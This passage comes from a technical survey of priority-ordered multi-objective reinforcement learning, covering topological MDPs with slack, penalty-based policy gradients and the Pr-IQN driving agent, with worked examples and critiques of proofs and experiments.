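| PPO | 53.4% | 43.6% | 56.6% |
| GRPO | 53.4% | 51.0% | 59.9% |

Adding the signals left the model less accurate than before training. The new rule handles only two objectives, and it guarantees only that an answer with a positive primary advantage stays above one with a negative primary advantage. The secondary objective can still reverse the order of two answers whose primary advantages have the same sign.

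In their 2026 paper on driving, Abouelazm and colleagues used the 2025 weighting scheme for the baselines. In the densest traffic, a standard agent trained on the weighted sum collided in 54 per cent of runs. Their best agent, which keeps the priorities separate during learning, collided in 35 per cent.

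## Topological MDPs: priorities as constraints with slack

An agent can also keep its rewards separate by treating each arrow of the priority graph as a limit on losses. *Abstractions in Reasoning for Long-Term Autonomy* (Wray, 2019), a doctoral thesis on robots and self-driving cars, gives every arrow a slack, which is the loss allowed on the higher objective. A designer can then let a car give up ten centimetres of clearance to save time, but not a metre. An arrow without slack can't express that limit. Wray calls the model a topological Markov decision process, or topological MDP. Wray, Tiomkin and colleagues (2022) turned it into a learning algorithm in *Multi-Objective Policy Gradients with Topological Constraints*.

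### One constraint for each arrow

The graph must have no loops and exactly one leaf, a node with no outgoing arrows. As before, Jᵢ(π) is the expected return of policy π on objective i. The planner takes the objectives in topological order, and for each objective i it solves

maximise Jᵢ(π)

subject to J*(w) − J_w(π) ≤ δ(w, v) for every arrow w → v in which v is i or lies above i.

Here δ(w, v) is the slack on the arrow, and J*(w) is the best return the planner found for w when it solved w's own problem, constraints included. The agent follows the policy that solves the leaf's problem. Wray requires a single leaf because two leaves could call for two different policies, and nothing in the graph would determine which one to use. Parallel chains therefore need an extra objective at the bottom. The diamond already qualifies:

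1. For r1, the planner finds the best possible return.
2. For r2, it finds the best return that keeps r1 within δ(1, 2) of its best.
3. For r3, it does the same with δ(1, 3).
4. For r4, it finds the best return that keeps r1 within both of those slacks, r2 within δ(2, 4) and r3 within δ(3, 4).

Because the constraints still apply at the leaf, the losses on r1 don't add up along the way, and the final loss is at most the smaller of r1's two slacks.

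Suppose the car behind the parked van has a single decision to make, and the slacks on safety and risk leave it three manoeuvres. Waiting gains 2 points of progress, creeping past in lane gains 5, and swinging wide gains 9 but loses a point of lane keeping. With a lane-keeping slack of 1, the car swings wide. With a slack of 0.5, it creeps past if it must always choose the same manoeuvre. But a policy that chooses between creeping and swinging wide with equal probability loses 0.5 points of lane keeping on average, which the slack allows, and averages 7 points of progress. Wray proves that some topological MDPs need randomised policies like this to reach the best value. The slack limits only the average loss, so the car can still cross the line on half of its trips.

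### Chains and fans

If the graph is a chain, every objective below the top has one parent, and the model is the lexicographic MDP with slack that Wray and colleagues introduced in 2015. This model measures losses from the best attainable value, so it avoids the cycles that can arise when options are compared in pairs with a tolerance. The choice still depends on which options are available.

In a fan, several parents with no arrows between them all point at one leaf. This graph gives the constrained MDP, a standard model in safe reinforcement learning, in which the agent maximises one reward while keeping each of the others above a fixed floor. A floor b on objective w corresponds to a slack of J*(w) − b. For example, if the safest policy has 0.2 collisions per thousand trips and the designer will accept 1, the slack is 0.8.

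The two ways of setting the limit differ when the designer asks for too much. A limit of 0.1 collisions per thousand trips is impossible here, while any slack on safety, even zero, leaves at least the safest policy. Wray prefers slack partly for this reason and partly because users find it more intuitive. (The advantage covers one constraint at a time, and two together can still conflict.)

Wray also distinguishes two versions of the constraint. The initial version applies only to the expected return from the starting state. A state that the car reaches once in a hundred trips can then involve a loss close to a hundred times the slack, because that loss is averaged over all trips. The universal version prevents this by applying the constraint from every state.

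### From whole policies to single actions

A constraint on a return is awkward to enforce, because whether an action is acceptable depends on what the agent does everywhere else. Both works therefore use an approximation called local action restriction, which tests each action in each state. Write Q*(w; s, a) for the value to objective w of taking action a in state s and then following w's best policy, and V*(w; s) for the value of following that policy from the start. An action passes if

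V*(w; s) − Q*(w; s, a) ≤ η(w, v),

where η is a local slack. Setting η = (1 − γ)δ guarantees that the total loss stays within δ, because losing η at every step adds up to η/(1 − γ), as with the tolerance in lexicographic learning. At γ = 0.99, a global slack of 10 becomes a local slack of 0.1.

Planning takes much less computation with this restriction. With 10 states and 4 actions there are 4¹⁰, or about a million, deterministic policies, but a list of the actions permitted in each state has at most 40 entries. If an objective has two parents, the planner keeps only the actions that satisfy both parents' constraints. The remaining problem is an ordinary MDP with fewer actions, which standard algorithms can solve.

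However, the local slack is set as if the agent will use its allowance at every step. A detour that loses 5 points only once fits within a global slack of 10 but fails a local test with a limit of 0.1. Wray proves that, for given restrictions on the higher objectives, every policy that passes the local tests also meets the universal constraint, and every policy that meets the universal constraint meets the initial one. The reverse doesn't hold, so the local tests can exclude good policies. Tercan and Prabhu consider the factor of (1 − γ) used to set the local slack too restrictive in practice.

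The thesis acknowledges a further problem with long graphs. If the tests exclude too much when the planner solves r2, the best return it finds for r2 is too low, and it then measures r4's allowance from that low figure. The final policy can fall short of the true best value of r2 by any amount and still appear within the slack.

### Penalties for a learning agent

A list of permitted actions works only when there are few states and the planner knows the transition probabilities. Wray and colleagues wanted a method for neural networks and continuous states, so they replaced each constraint with a penalty. The penalty is a multiplier β times the excess loss,

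C(s, a) = max{0, V*(w; s) − Q*(w; s, a) − η(w, v)}.

With a local slack of 1, an action that loses 0.2 of the higher objective incurs no penalty, and one that loses 1.5 has an excess of 0.5. Taking the maximum with zero keeps the penalty from turning into a bonus when the loss is below the slack. The textbook version of the method leaves the maximum out, so the action that loses 0.2 would earn a bonus of 0.8β. The agent would then give up some of its own objective to stay further inside the limit than the constraint requires.

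The multiplier must be large enough that breaking a constraint never pays. For objective i in state s, Wray and colleagues show that this requires

β ≥ (Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, â)) / (total excess of a)

for every action a that breaks a constraint, where â is the best action that breaks none. Suppose that speeding past the van gains 8 more points of progress than the best permitted action. If it exceeds the slack by 0.5, β must be at least 16. If it exceeds the slack by only 0.01, β must be at least 800. With continuous actions the excess can be arbitrarily small, so a designer may be unable to name a safe multiplier in advance. The paper doesn't report which multipliers its experiments used.

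To train the network, the method follows the gradient of the return with respect to the policy's parameters θ. For an ordinary reward, a standard theorem gives this gradient as

∂Jᵢ/∂θ = Σₛ d(s) Σₐ (∂π(a|s)/∂θ) Qᵢ(s, a),

where d(s) measures how often the policy visits state s. The paper's main theorem is that the same formula holds when Qᵢ includes the penalties. The proof is short. The penalties depend on the best values of the higher objectives, which are already fixed when training reaches objective i. They don't change with θ, so the reward minus the penalties behaves like any other reward.

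The resulting algorithm is called topological policy optimisation. It builds on proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy-gradient method that limits how far each update can move the policy.

1. The algorithm sorts the objectives topologically.
2. It trains the policy on the first objective with PPO. This also produces a critic, a network that estimates how much return to expect from each state.
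3. It moves to the next objective and continues training the same policy, now with penalties calculated from the critics of the objectives above.
4. It stores the new critic and repeats step 3 until it has trained on the leaf.

In the diamond, r2 and r3 can come in either order. The penalties for r3 involve only r1, so the order affects r3's training only through the policy it starts from. The theorem assumes exact best values for the higher objectives, but the algorithm has only the critics' estimates. An error in the critic for r1 affects the penalties for every objective below r1.

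### A robot with three errands

Wray and colleagues tested the algorithm on a robot that moves around a home. It has three objectives:

- **Goal:** The robot loses a point for every step until it reaches a target location, where the run ends.
- **Avoid:** It loses a point for every step it spends in one rectangular region.
- **Monitor:** It gains a point for every step it spends in another.

The agent loses a point on each of the three objectives when it bumps into a wall. The simulations used three chain graphs and one fan graph with avoid and monitor above goal. For each graph, the researchers varied the slack between 0 and 100, trained the agent for 300,000 iterations and recorded the values of all three objectives.

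The values changed as expected. When goal was at the bottom, more slack lowered the values of avoid and monitor and raised the value of goal, and these changes were sharper in the fan than in the chains. When goal was at the top, more slack on it let the other two improve.

They also ran the chain monitor → avoid → goal on a real robot in a household. With zero slack on both arrows, the robot favoured monitoring and incurred a penalty for entering the region it should avoid. With a slack of 100 on the first arrow, it went around that region on its way to the goal. Zero slack on monitoring is an odd choice here, because every step in the monitored region earns a point and reaching the goal ends the run, so a robot that strictly followed the priority would never leave.

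A slack of 100 is also hard to interpret. The plots label it η, the symbol for local slack, but the robot loses only a few points by taking a single step that it can undo. If the label is right, a slack of 100 allows almost any move, and the household test compares a strict priority for monitoring with hardly any priority.

The experiments have no baselines, so they can't show whether the method does better than a weighted sum or an existing algorithm for constrained MDPs. Wray and colleagues leave the analysis of convergence to future work and describe the paper as mainly theoretical. None of the four graphs combines ranked and unranked parents as the diamond does, although the diamond is the paper's example of a general graph. The thesis doesn't test such a graph either, because its route-planning experiments use a chain of only two objectives.

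### When two parents disagree

The missing test matters because the method can fail when an objective has more than one parent. Suppose there is one state and one decision. Two unranked objectives lie above a third, both arrows have zero slack, and the two available actions are worth (1, 0) and (0, 1) to the parents. The best value for each parent is 1, so the constraints require a policy worth at least 1 to both. Neither action meets this requirement, and randomising doesn't help, since a policy that takes the first action with probability p is worth (p, 1 − p), and these values can't both be 1. The third objective's problem therefore has no solution.

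Wray and colleagues state in a proof that some action always satisfies all the constraints. They argue that each parent has an action with no loss, its own best action. This is true, but the constraints require a single action whose loss is within the slack for every parent, and here each parent has a different best action. The next step, the bound on β, assumes that such an action exists, so it doesn't repair the argument. The theorems hold whenever one does exist. In a chain one always does, because the parent's best action also satisfies the constraints from every objective higher up. The gap therefore affects only graphs in which some objective has several parents, which include every single-leaf graph that leaves a pair of objectives unranked.

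Wray correctly notes in the thesis that there may be no policy acceptable to every parent, in which case the planner should report that the problem is infeasible.

The penalty method would give no such warning. In the example, each action falls short by 1 on one parent. With the same multiplier for both parents, the penalties are equal and the third objective decides between the actions, which the dominance rule never allows. If the second action were worth (0, 2), the first would fall short by 2 and the second by 1, so a large multiplier would favour the second. Adding the parents' values with equal weights would lead to the same choice. When the constraints can't all hold, the multipliers act as the exchange rates that the graph was meant to avoid.

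Constraints can conflict even if the graph ranks every pair of rewards. Suppose the chain safety → comfort → progress has an additional arrow from safety straight to progress. Under the dominance rule this arrow is redundant, since a path already connects the two, but in a topological MDP it adds a constraint with its own slack. Let the arrow from safety to comfort have a slack of 5 and the other two a slack of zero, and suppose the two available trips score (10, 0) and (5, 8) on safety and comfort. The best comfort value is then 8, since the slack allows a loss of 5 points of safety. When progress is optimized, the zero slacks require a trip with a comfort of 8 and a safety of 10, and neither trip has both.

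### Two meanings for a missing arrow

Under the dominance rule, the graph means only that neither parent outranks the other. In the example with actions worth (1, 0) and (0, 1), both actions are therefore non-dominated, since each is better for one parent. In a topological MDP, the same graph is a requirement to satisfy both parents.

The two readings agree when every arrow has zero slack. In that case, a topological MDP has a solution exactly when some policy ranks at or above every other policy under the dominance rule.

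- Suppose a solution exists. It gives each objective the best value possible without any loss on the objectives above it. Compare it with a policy that has different values. At each topmost difference the two tie on everything higher, so the solution must be the better one there, and it wins overall.
- Now suppose some policy ranks at or above all the others. No policy can match it on everything above objective i and beat it on i, so it reaches the best value for each objective in turn and meets every constraint.

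Zero slack therefore fails whenever the priorities leave a real choice between options. In the example of the four trajectories past an obstacle, b (in lane but too close) and c (over the line with enough room) are both non-dominated under the diamond, so the topological MDP has no solution until the designer adds some slack. The table assumes zero slack on blockage and uses the earlier values, with one point for each violation.

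| Slack on clearance | Slack on lane keeping | Trajectories allowed | Chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | none | no solution |
| 1 | 0 | b | b |
| 0 | 1 | c, d | c |
| 1 | 1 | b, c, d | b, the shortest |

Each of the last three settings produces a decision, but the designer made it by choosing the slacks. In the second row, the car may give up clearance but not lane keeping, which has the same effect here as ranking lane keeping higher. In the last row, path length determines the decision, although it is the least important objective.

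Intermediate slacks can favour compromises. If a third action worth (0.6, 0.6) is added to the example with (1, 0) and (0, 1), a slack of 0.4 for each parent makes it the only acceptable choice, while the dominance rule keeps all three. This would suit a designer who left the pair unranked because both objectives need to reach a decent level, but not one who had no basis for comparing them, since choosing these slacks also means deciding how large a loss on one is acceptable alongside a loss on the other.

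With positive slack, the agent may also choose an action that the dominance rule rejects. Suppose two actions have values (0.6, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.5) for the parents. Under the dominance rule, the first is strictly better, whatever their values for the leaf. In a topological MDP whose slack allows both, the agent takes the second if it has the higher value for the leaf. Slack is meant to allow such choices, and this answers the objection that an arrow makes the car give up an hour for a centimetre.

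*Multi-Objective Policy Gradients with Topological Constraints* appeared at a robotics conference in 2022, and few researchers seem to have built on its model since. Rustagi and colleagues' 2025 planner extends the earlier lexicographic model instead. Abouelazm and colleagues' 2026 work on driving also uses directed graphs, but its arrows stand for precedence between rewards and have no slack.

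## Preordered rewards in distributional reinforcement learning

An agent can also follow a priority graph without slack, by comparing its actions on one objective at a time and passing the results along the graph's arrows. In 2026, Abouelazm and colleagues built a driving agent that works this way. It learns separate value estimates for each objective and drops actions that do worse on the more important ones. They trained it with a total order of rewards and with a partial order.

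### The model and its action relations

They call the model a Preordered Multi-Objective Markov Decision Process, or Pr-MOMDP. Formally, it is the tuple

⟨S, A, P, R, γ, ⪰⟩,

where S is the set of states, A the set of actions, P the transition probabilities, R the reward vector and γ a list of discount factors, one for each objective. These five make up an ordinary multi-objective Markov decision process. The addition is ⪰, a preorder over the reward components. A car's sensors never show it the full state of a junction, so the driving agent has to act on observations instead of states, but this doesn't change the preorder.

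The preorder ranks rewards, and the agent has to choose between actions. The model therefore defines three relations between actions a and b:

- **Dominance:** a dominates b if a is better on some objective that ranks above every objective on which b is better.
- **Indifference:** a and b are indifferent if neither dominates the other.
- **Incomparability:** a and b are incomparable if a is better on one objective, b is better on another, and neither of those objectives ranks above the other.

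Abouelazm and colleagues adapted these relations from *Sampling-Based Motion Planning with Preordered Objectives* (2025), in which Patrick Halder and Matthias Althoff compare sampled trajectories under a preorder. Halder, Althoff and three co-authors mention two limitations of that approach in *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*. It is only probabilistically complete, meaning that its chance of finding a solution, if one exists, approaches certainty as the number of samples grows. It can also return several incomparable trajectories, so another way of choosing between them is needed. Their own 2026 planner uses a total order.

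The relations in the Pr-MOMDP overlap, because indifference covers conflicts as well as ties. If the graph has no ties, any two indifferent actions with different reward vectors are also incomparable. Incomparability also overlaps with dominance. In the diamond graph, (1, 1, 0, 0) dominates (0, 0, 1, 0) because it is better on r1, which ranks above everything else. The two actions also meet the definition of incomparable, because the first is better on r2, the second on r3, and the graph doesn't rank r2 against r3.

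### One gain above every loss

The Pr-MOMDP's definition of dominance is also narrower than the rulebook rule. It requires a single gain to outrank all the losses, as in van Benthem and Grossi's shortcut for "strictly better". The rulebook rule, as Muhammetkulyyev and colleagues state it, lets different gains outrank different losses.

The difference can break transitivity. Suppose the only arrows are r1 → r3 and r2 → r4, and there are three actions:

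x = (1, 1, 0, 0), y = (0, 1, 1, 0), z = (0, 0, 1, 1).

- **x against y:** x is better on r1 and y on r3. Since r1 ranks above r3, x dominates y.
- **y against z:** y is better on r2 and z on r4. Since r2 ranks above r4, y dominates z.
- **x against z:** x is better on r1 and r2, and z on r3 and r4. Neither r1 nor r2 ranks above both r3 and r4, so x does not dominate z.

Under the rulebook rule, x beats z because r1 makes up for the loss on r3 and r2 makes up for the loss on r4.

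When all three actions are available, only x is non-dominated. If y becomes unavailable, z is also non-dominated, so removing an action the agent would never have taken gives it a new option. However, the definition can't produce cycles, because whenever it ranks one action above another, the rulebook rule does too, and the rulebook rule has no cycles.

With four components and no ties, the definitions disagree only on graphs made of two separate chains like these. They always agree when the graph consists of priority levels, as the chain and the diamond do, because any gain in the highest level where two actions differ ranks above everything in the levels below. Both hierarchies in the driving experiments consist of levels, so the narrower definition cannot have affected the results.

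### Comparing distributions of returns

The relations above compare rewards from a single step, but an agent must also consider later rewards. Ordinary action values are averages of the return. Distributional reinforcement learning estimates the distribution of an action's possible returns, usually through quantiles. The 10 per cent quantile, for example, is the value that the return falls below one time in ten.

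Abouelazm and colleagues extend implicit quantile networks (IQN), in which a neural network receives an observation and a fraction τ between 0 and 1, and outputs the corresponding quantile of the return for each action. Their version, Pr-IQN, has one output head for each objective. The heads share an encoder that turns the sensor data into a compact representation, so adding an objective requires only one more head.

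Because value estimates are noisy, Pr-IQN compares actions with a tolerance, using a measure called quantile dominance (QD). For each objective:

1. The agent normalises the quantile estimates by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation σ.
2. At each sampled quantile, it takes the highest estimate among all actions. Together these form an ideal profile, which usually belongs to no single action.
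3. It measures how far each action falls short of the profile, averaged over the quantiles. The action's score is minus this distance.
4. QD from a to b is the score of a minus the score of b. If it is greater than the tolerance ε, a dominates b on this objective. If it is between −ε and ε, the two tie.

Suppose the car is at a junction and the agent samples three quantiles of progress for each of three manoeuvres. These invented estimates have a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2.

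| Manoeuvre | Estimates | Normalised | Distance from ideal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push in | 6, 11, 13 | −2, 0.5, 1.5 | 0.50 |
| Creep forward | 9, 11, 12 | −0.5, 0.5, 1 | 0.17 |
| Wait | 8, 10, 10 | −1, 0, 0 | 0.83 |
| Ideal profile | 9, 11, 13 | −0.5, 0.5, 1.5 | 0 |

QD from creeping forward to pushing in is −0.17 + 0.50 = 0.33. Creeping forward dominates with a tolerance of 0.2, but the two tie with a tolerance of 0.4, and the choice then depends on lower-priority objectives.

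The purpose of the measure is to compare whole distributions without reducing them to a single statistic, but it does reduce them to one. The ideal profile is never below an action's own estimate, so an action's distance from the profile is just the average of the profile minus the average of the action's estimates. When the agent subtracts one score from another, the profile cancels out:

QD(a → b) = (average estimate for a − average estimate for b) / σ.

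In the example, the average returns are 10.67 for creeping forward and 10 for pushing in, and their difference divided by 2 is 0.33. Quantile dominance therefore compares average returns, measured in standard deviations. An action that returns −10 one time in ten and 0 otherwise gets the same score as an action that always returns −1. Learning the whole distribution may still help the network estimate the average, but the distribution's shape doesn't affect which action wins.

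The effect of the tolerance also depends on σ. Abouelazm and colleagues normalise the estimates for each objective separately, but don't specify whether σ comes only from the estimates in the current situation. If it does, σ will be tiny when no collision is likely, because all the safety estimates will be close to zero. Dividing by it would magnify any remaining noise, and the safety objective could then rule out actions that are as safe as the ones it keeps.

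### One pass through the graph

Quantile dominance compares actions on one objective. To combine the objectives, the algorithm goes through them in topological order. For each objective, it keeps a list of results from comparing pairs of actions and a set of remaining actions, called the optimal subset.

1. The algorithm copies the verdicts from the objective's parents. Lower objectives can't overturn them.
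2. It applies quantile dominance to the pairs that are still undecided and adds the new verdicts.
3. If the verdicts on a pair point both ways, it marks the pair as incomparable, and neither action can eliminate the other.
4. It merges the parents' optimal subsets and removes every action that loses to another action in the merged set.

The number of passes through these steps equals the number of objectives, so the running time grows linearly with the number of objectives.

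This example uses the diamond and a new set of actions, x = (0, 1, 0, 0), y = (0, 0, 1, 5) and z = (0, 0, 0, 9). To keep the arithmetic simple, the values are exact and not normalised, and the tolerance is below 1.

| Objective | Verdicts | Optimal subset |
|---|---|---|
| r1 | none, since all three tie | x, y, z |
| r2 | x beats y and z | x |
| r3 | y beats x and z | y |
| r4 | x and y beat z, and the verdicts on x and y point both ways | x, y |

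No undecided pairs remain at r4, so the 9 points z would earn there never count. The dominance rule gives the same answer, because x and y are incomparable and each beats z.

The last row depends on how the algorithm merges the subset from r2, which contains only x, with the subset from r3, which contains only y. Abouelazm and colleagues call this operation Agg. They say it combines the parents' subsets and removes only those actions that lose to a surviving action without a conflict, but they don't give a formula. Agg can't be the intersection, which would be empty here, because they state that every optimal subset contains at least one action.

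The union works in this example but can lose compromises. In the obstacle example, trajectory b stays in its lane but passes too close, c leaves enough room but crosses the line, and e does half of each. Clearance keeps only c and lane keeping keeps only b, so their union drops e, even though the dominance rule keeps it. The verdicts give no reason to drop e, because for every pair of these trajectories, clearance favors one and lane keeping favors the other. An algorithm that merged only the verdicts, and applied them to all the actions at the end, would keep all three.

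With exact values and no tolerance, merging the verdicts this way gives the right answer in general. The algorithm makes a new verdict only at the topmost differences between two actions, where they differ on an objective and tie on everything above it. Merging these verdicts is therefore equivalent to the shorter test for the dominance rule, not to the narrower definition in the same paper. In the graph with two separate chains, the algorithm ranks (1, 1, 0, 0) above (0, 0, 1, 1).

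A positive tolerance makes the merging step matter even more. Here are three actions under the diamond, with a tolerance of 1 on every objective:

| Action | r1 | r2 | r3 | r4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 5 |
| Q | 0 | 0 | 1.2 | 0 |
| R | 0 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0 |

On r2, R beats Q and the other pairs tie, which leaves P and R. On r3, Q beats P and the other pairs tie, which leaves Q and R. Only P and R are still undecided at r4, where P beats R. Every action now loses to another, so if the algorithm takes the union of the two subsets, it ends with an empty set.

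Removing losing actions during the merge prevents this, but the result depends on how the algorithm removes them. If it removes P and Q together, because each has already lost to another action, R is the final choice. If it removes Q first, the only action that beat P is gone, so P stays and beats R at r4. This gap affects only partial orders, because each objective in a chain has at most one parent and there is nothing to merge.

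### Training targets and the final choice

The optimal subsets also shape what the agent learns. In ordinary multi-objective Q-learning, each objective's estimate assumes that the agent's next action will be the best one for that objective. Pr-IQN restricts this to the objective's optimal subset:

target for objective i = rᵢ + γ × Zᵢ(next observation, best action for i in its optimal subset),

where Zᵢ is the estimated quantile of the return on objective i, and "best" means the highest average over the quantiles. The network adjusts its current quantile estimates towards these targets.

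Skalse and colleagues' lexicographic algorithm has a similar restriction, but for each objective it uses only the filters of higher-priority objectives, while Pr-IQN also applies that objective's own filter.

When the agent drives, it picks an action uniformly at random from the optimal subset of the leaf. Abouelazm and colleagues took this rule from Halder and Althoff's planner. If a graph has several leaves, they combine the leaves' subsets by adding an artificial leaf below them.

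The training targets don't allow for this random choice. Suppose the car is about to reach a situation in which x and y from the diamond example both survive. The target for the r2 head assumes that the agent will take x, which is worth 1 on r2. The targets for the r3 and r4 heads assume that it will take y, which is worth 1 on r3 and 5 on r4. But the agent will take each action half the time, so the true averages are 0.5, 0.5 and 2.5, which are half the targets.

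### Tests at simulated junctions

Abouelazm and colleagues tested Pr-IQN in CARLA, a driving simulator, at junctions without traffic lights. The car had a forward-facing camera and a laser scanner. Its agent chose a target speed and a sideways offset from the centre of the lane, and a separate planner turned these into a trajectory. The agent trained at several T-junctions and four-way junctions, with obstacles and other vehicles placed at random. The researchers then tested it at one T-junction and two four-way junctions that were absent from training.

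The total order ranked safety first, followed by risk, lane keeping, progress and comfort. Safety covered collisions and leaving the road. The partial order was the same, except that it didn't rank risk and lane keeping against each other.

Two of the three baselines, a standard IQN agent and an ensemble with as many heads as objectives, learned from a sum of the rewards weighted by the 2025 scheme. The third, mean-aggregated IQN, had one head for each objective and chose actions by the unweighted average of the heads.

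Abouelazm and colleagues trained each agent with three different random seeds and tested each trained agent three times. They repeated this at three traffic densities, measured as the share of the maximum number of vehicles. The table gives the percentage of successful trips, with the standard deviation across seeds and runs. All Pr-IQN agents in the table use a tolerance of 0.2.

| Agent | Density 0.5 | Density 0.75 | Density 1.0 |
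|---|---|---|---|
| IQN, weighted sum | 73.7 ± 8.4 | 51.3 ± 15.6 | 43.4 ± 17.7 |
| Ensemble, weighted sum | 70.4 ± 16.0 | 53.2 ± 18.4 | 49.8 ± 16.4 |
| Mean-aggregated IQN | 59.4 ± 4.2 | 37.4 ± 6.5 | 39.1 ± 4.8 |
| Pr-IQN, total order | 81.6 ± 3.0 | 67.9 ± 3.2 | 63.7 ± 4.3 |
| Pr-IQN, total order, not enforced in training | 81.6 ± 4.7 | 64.6 ± 3.0 | 61.2 ± 4.4 |
| Pr-IQN, partial order | 79.7 ± 8.7 | 63.0 ± 7.2 | 64.2 ± 3.5 |
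| Pr-IQN, partial order, not enforced in training | 69.2 ± 8.7 | 51.4 ± 16.8 | 50.3 ± 14.1 |

Keeping the priorities separate improved performance. With the total order, the agent's success rate was 8 percentage points higher than IQN's in the lightest traffic and 20 points higher in the densest, and its results varied much less between runs. In the two control agents, neither the ensemble's extra heads nor the mean-aggregated agent's separate value estimates produced a similar gain, which makes some other explanations less likely.

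Along with its higher success rate, the total-order agent did better than IQN on the lower objectives. Its safety penalties were 42 to 61 per cent smaller, depending on the traffic, its risk penalties 36 to 41 per cent smaller, and its lane-keeping penalties 29 to 37 per cent smaller. It also completed more of its route on average.

It is harder to tell how much of this comes from the priorities. Since the 2025 weights don't guarantee the intended priorities, steeper weights might have narrowed the gap. The experiments also didn't include a comparison with an earlier lexicographic method, such as that of Skalse and colleagues. Each row of the table is based on only three trained agents, and the gain in the lightest traffic is about the size of IQN's standard deviation, so that gain is much less certain than the gains in heavier traffic.

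### What the ablations show

When Abouelazm and colleagues raised the tolerance from 0.2 to 0.4, the total-order agent's success rate in the densest traffic fell from 63.7 to 45.5 per cent, which is below the ensemble's. They didn't test tolerances below 0.2. They chose the best setting using the same tests in which they compared it with the baselines, which probably makes the result look slightly better than it is.

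They also replaced quantile dominance with two other ways of scoring an action. Mean-variance takes both the average return and how much the return varies into account. Conditional value-at-risk averages only the worst part of the distribution. These are the success rates with the total order enforced in training and a tolerance of 0.4:

| Comparison | Density 0.5 | Density 0.75 | Density 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
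| Quantile dominance | 76.3% | 58.0% | 45.5% |
| Mean-variance | 63.5% | 40.0% | 36.5% |
| Conditional value-at-risk | 51.8% | 27.5% | 22.4% |

Abouelazm and colleagues attribute the lower scores to the loss of information when a distribution becomes a single number. This can't be the whole explanation, because quantile dominance amounts to comparing averages, which are also single numbers. The ablation is stronger evidence that comparing averages worked better here than comparing risk-sensitive statistics, though even that is uncertain because a tolerance of 0.4 may be stricter on one scale than on another.

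Enforcing the total order during training, and not only when choosing actions, gave mixed results. It raised the success rate by about 3 percentage points in the two heavier traffic settings and not at all in the lightest. But it also raised the collision rate at every density (from 27.7 to 31.4 per cent at density 0.75, for example). The agent trained without enforcement had slightly fewer collisions and departures from the road, combined, at all three densities. It succeeded less often because up to 4.5 per cent of its trips ended without success, a collision or a departure from the road, presumably because the car got stuck. Since safety is at the top of the hierarchy, the agent with more successes and more collisions isn't obviously the better one. The differences in safety are small, however, and could be due to chance.

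### The unranked pair

Enforcement during training mattered more for the partial order. Without it, the success rate was 10 to 14 points lower, and at the two lower densities the agent did no better than IQN. Abouelazm and colleagues conclude that the training targets should match the structure the agent uses to make decisions. But two of the three standard deviations in that row are very large, so one badly trained agent may account for part of the drop.

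With enforcement, leaving risk and lane keeping unranked made no clear difference. The partial order's success rate was 1.9 and 4.9 percentage points below the total order's at the two lower traffic densities and 0.5 points above it at the highest. Collision rates were similar. The car left the road more often under the partial order (3.2 per cent of trips versus 1.0 in the lightest traffic, and 1.4 versus 0.7 in the densest), but these events were so rare that the difference may be due to chance.

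This is weak evidence about partial orders in general. Abouelazm and colleagues tried only one partial order, and it left only one of the ten pairs of objectives unranked. They didn't test the other chain, which would rank lane keeping above risk. If that chain did much worse, leaving the pair unranked would have protected a designer from choosing it by mistake, with little loss in performance. If both chains did equally well, the ranking of risk and lane keeping wouldn't matter at these junctions. Abouelazm and colleagues plan to extend the method to larger preorders, which could leave more than one pair unranked.

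## Partial orders over uncertain outcomes

A priority graph doesn't determine what to compare when an action can have several outcomes. Pr-IQN in effect compares average returns. There are several other ways to compare actions, and they can lead to opposite choices.

### What the graph compares

Suppose safety ranks above progress, and a car at a junction can follow one of two policies. If it goes now, it gains 10 points of progress on 99 trips in 100. On the other trip it collides, which scores −1 on safety and 0 on progress. If it waits for a long gap, it never collides but gains only 4 points on each trip. Each pair in the table gives safety first.

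| Compared quantity | Go now | Wait | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards in the first step | (0, 1) | (0, 0) | Go now |
| Expected returns | (−0.01, 9.9) | (0, 4) | Wait |
| 5 per cent quantiles | (0, 10) | (0, 4) | Go now |
| Averages of the worst 5 per cent | (−0.2, 8) | (0, 4) | Wait |
| Whole outcomes | (0, 10) or, rarely, (−1, 0) | (0, 4) | Neither |

The first-step rewards don't include the collision because it happens later. Expected returns include it, but any difference in safety takes priority over progress, so the car would wait even if going caused one collision in a billion trips. The 5 per cent quantile doesn't reflect events rarer than one trip in 20. Conditional value-at-risk, the average of the worst 5 per cent of returns, includes these events and gives them more weight than the ordinary average does.

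Wongpiromsarn lets the designer choose a different summary for each rule, and a threshold. With a threshold of 0.02 on the expected safety loss, the two policies tie on safety and the car goes. The model also accounts for how other road users react, so each trajectory has its own distribution of outcomes. For example, a car that slows down near a crossing makes a pedestrian more likely to step out. The algorithm in *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* refines the graph to a total order before it searches for a policy. The best policy under that order is also non-dominated under the original graph.

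Whether to average returns before valuing them depends partly on how often someone will use the policy. Roijers and colleagues recommend averaging first when one user runs the policy many times and the returns add up. Someone who runs it once should instead value each possible result and then average those values. In one example from Roijers and colleagues, a policy has the higher expected return on both objectives but is worth nothing to the user in any single run. *An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments* (2024) gives the example of a treatment that trades a cure against side effects, where each patient cares about their own result rather than the average over patients.

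Options with the same expected return can also differ in risk. *A Micro-Objective Perspective of Reinforcement Learning* (Li and Czarnecki, 2019) compares two investments. One gains 10 with probability 0.9 and otherwise loses 10, while the other gains 20 with probability 0.7 and otherwise loses 20. Both have an expected return of 8, but an investor who can't afford to lose more than 15 needs the first. Li and Czarnecki give each event its own component, worth 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so the component's expected value is the event's probability. The designer can then define a partial order over vectors of these probabilities, such as one that ranks a plan lower if its chance of losing 20 reaches a set limit.

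Summarising each component separately also doesn't show which losses occur together. Suppose one manoeuvre leads to both a near miss and a line crossing on half of all trips and to neither on the rest. Another always leads to exactly one of the two, each equally often. The averages and quantiles of each component are the same for both manoeuvres, so distinguishing them requires comparing whole trips.

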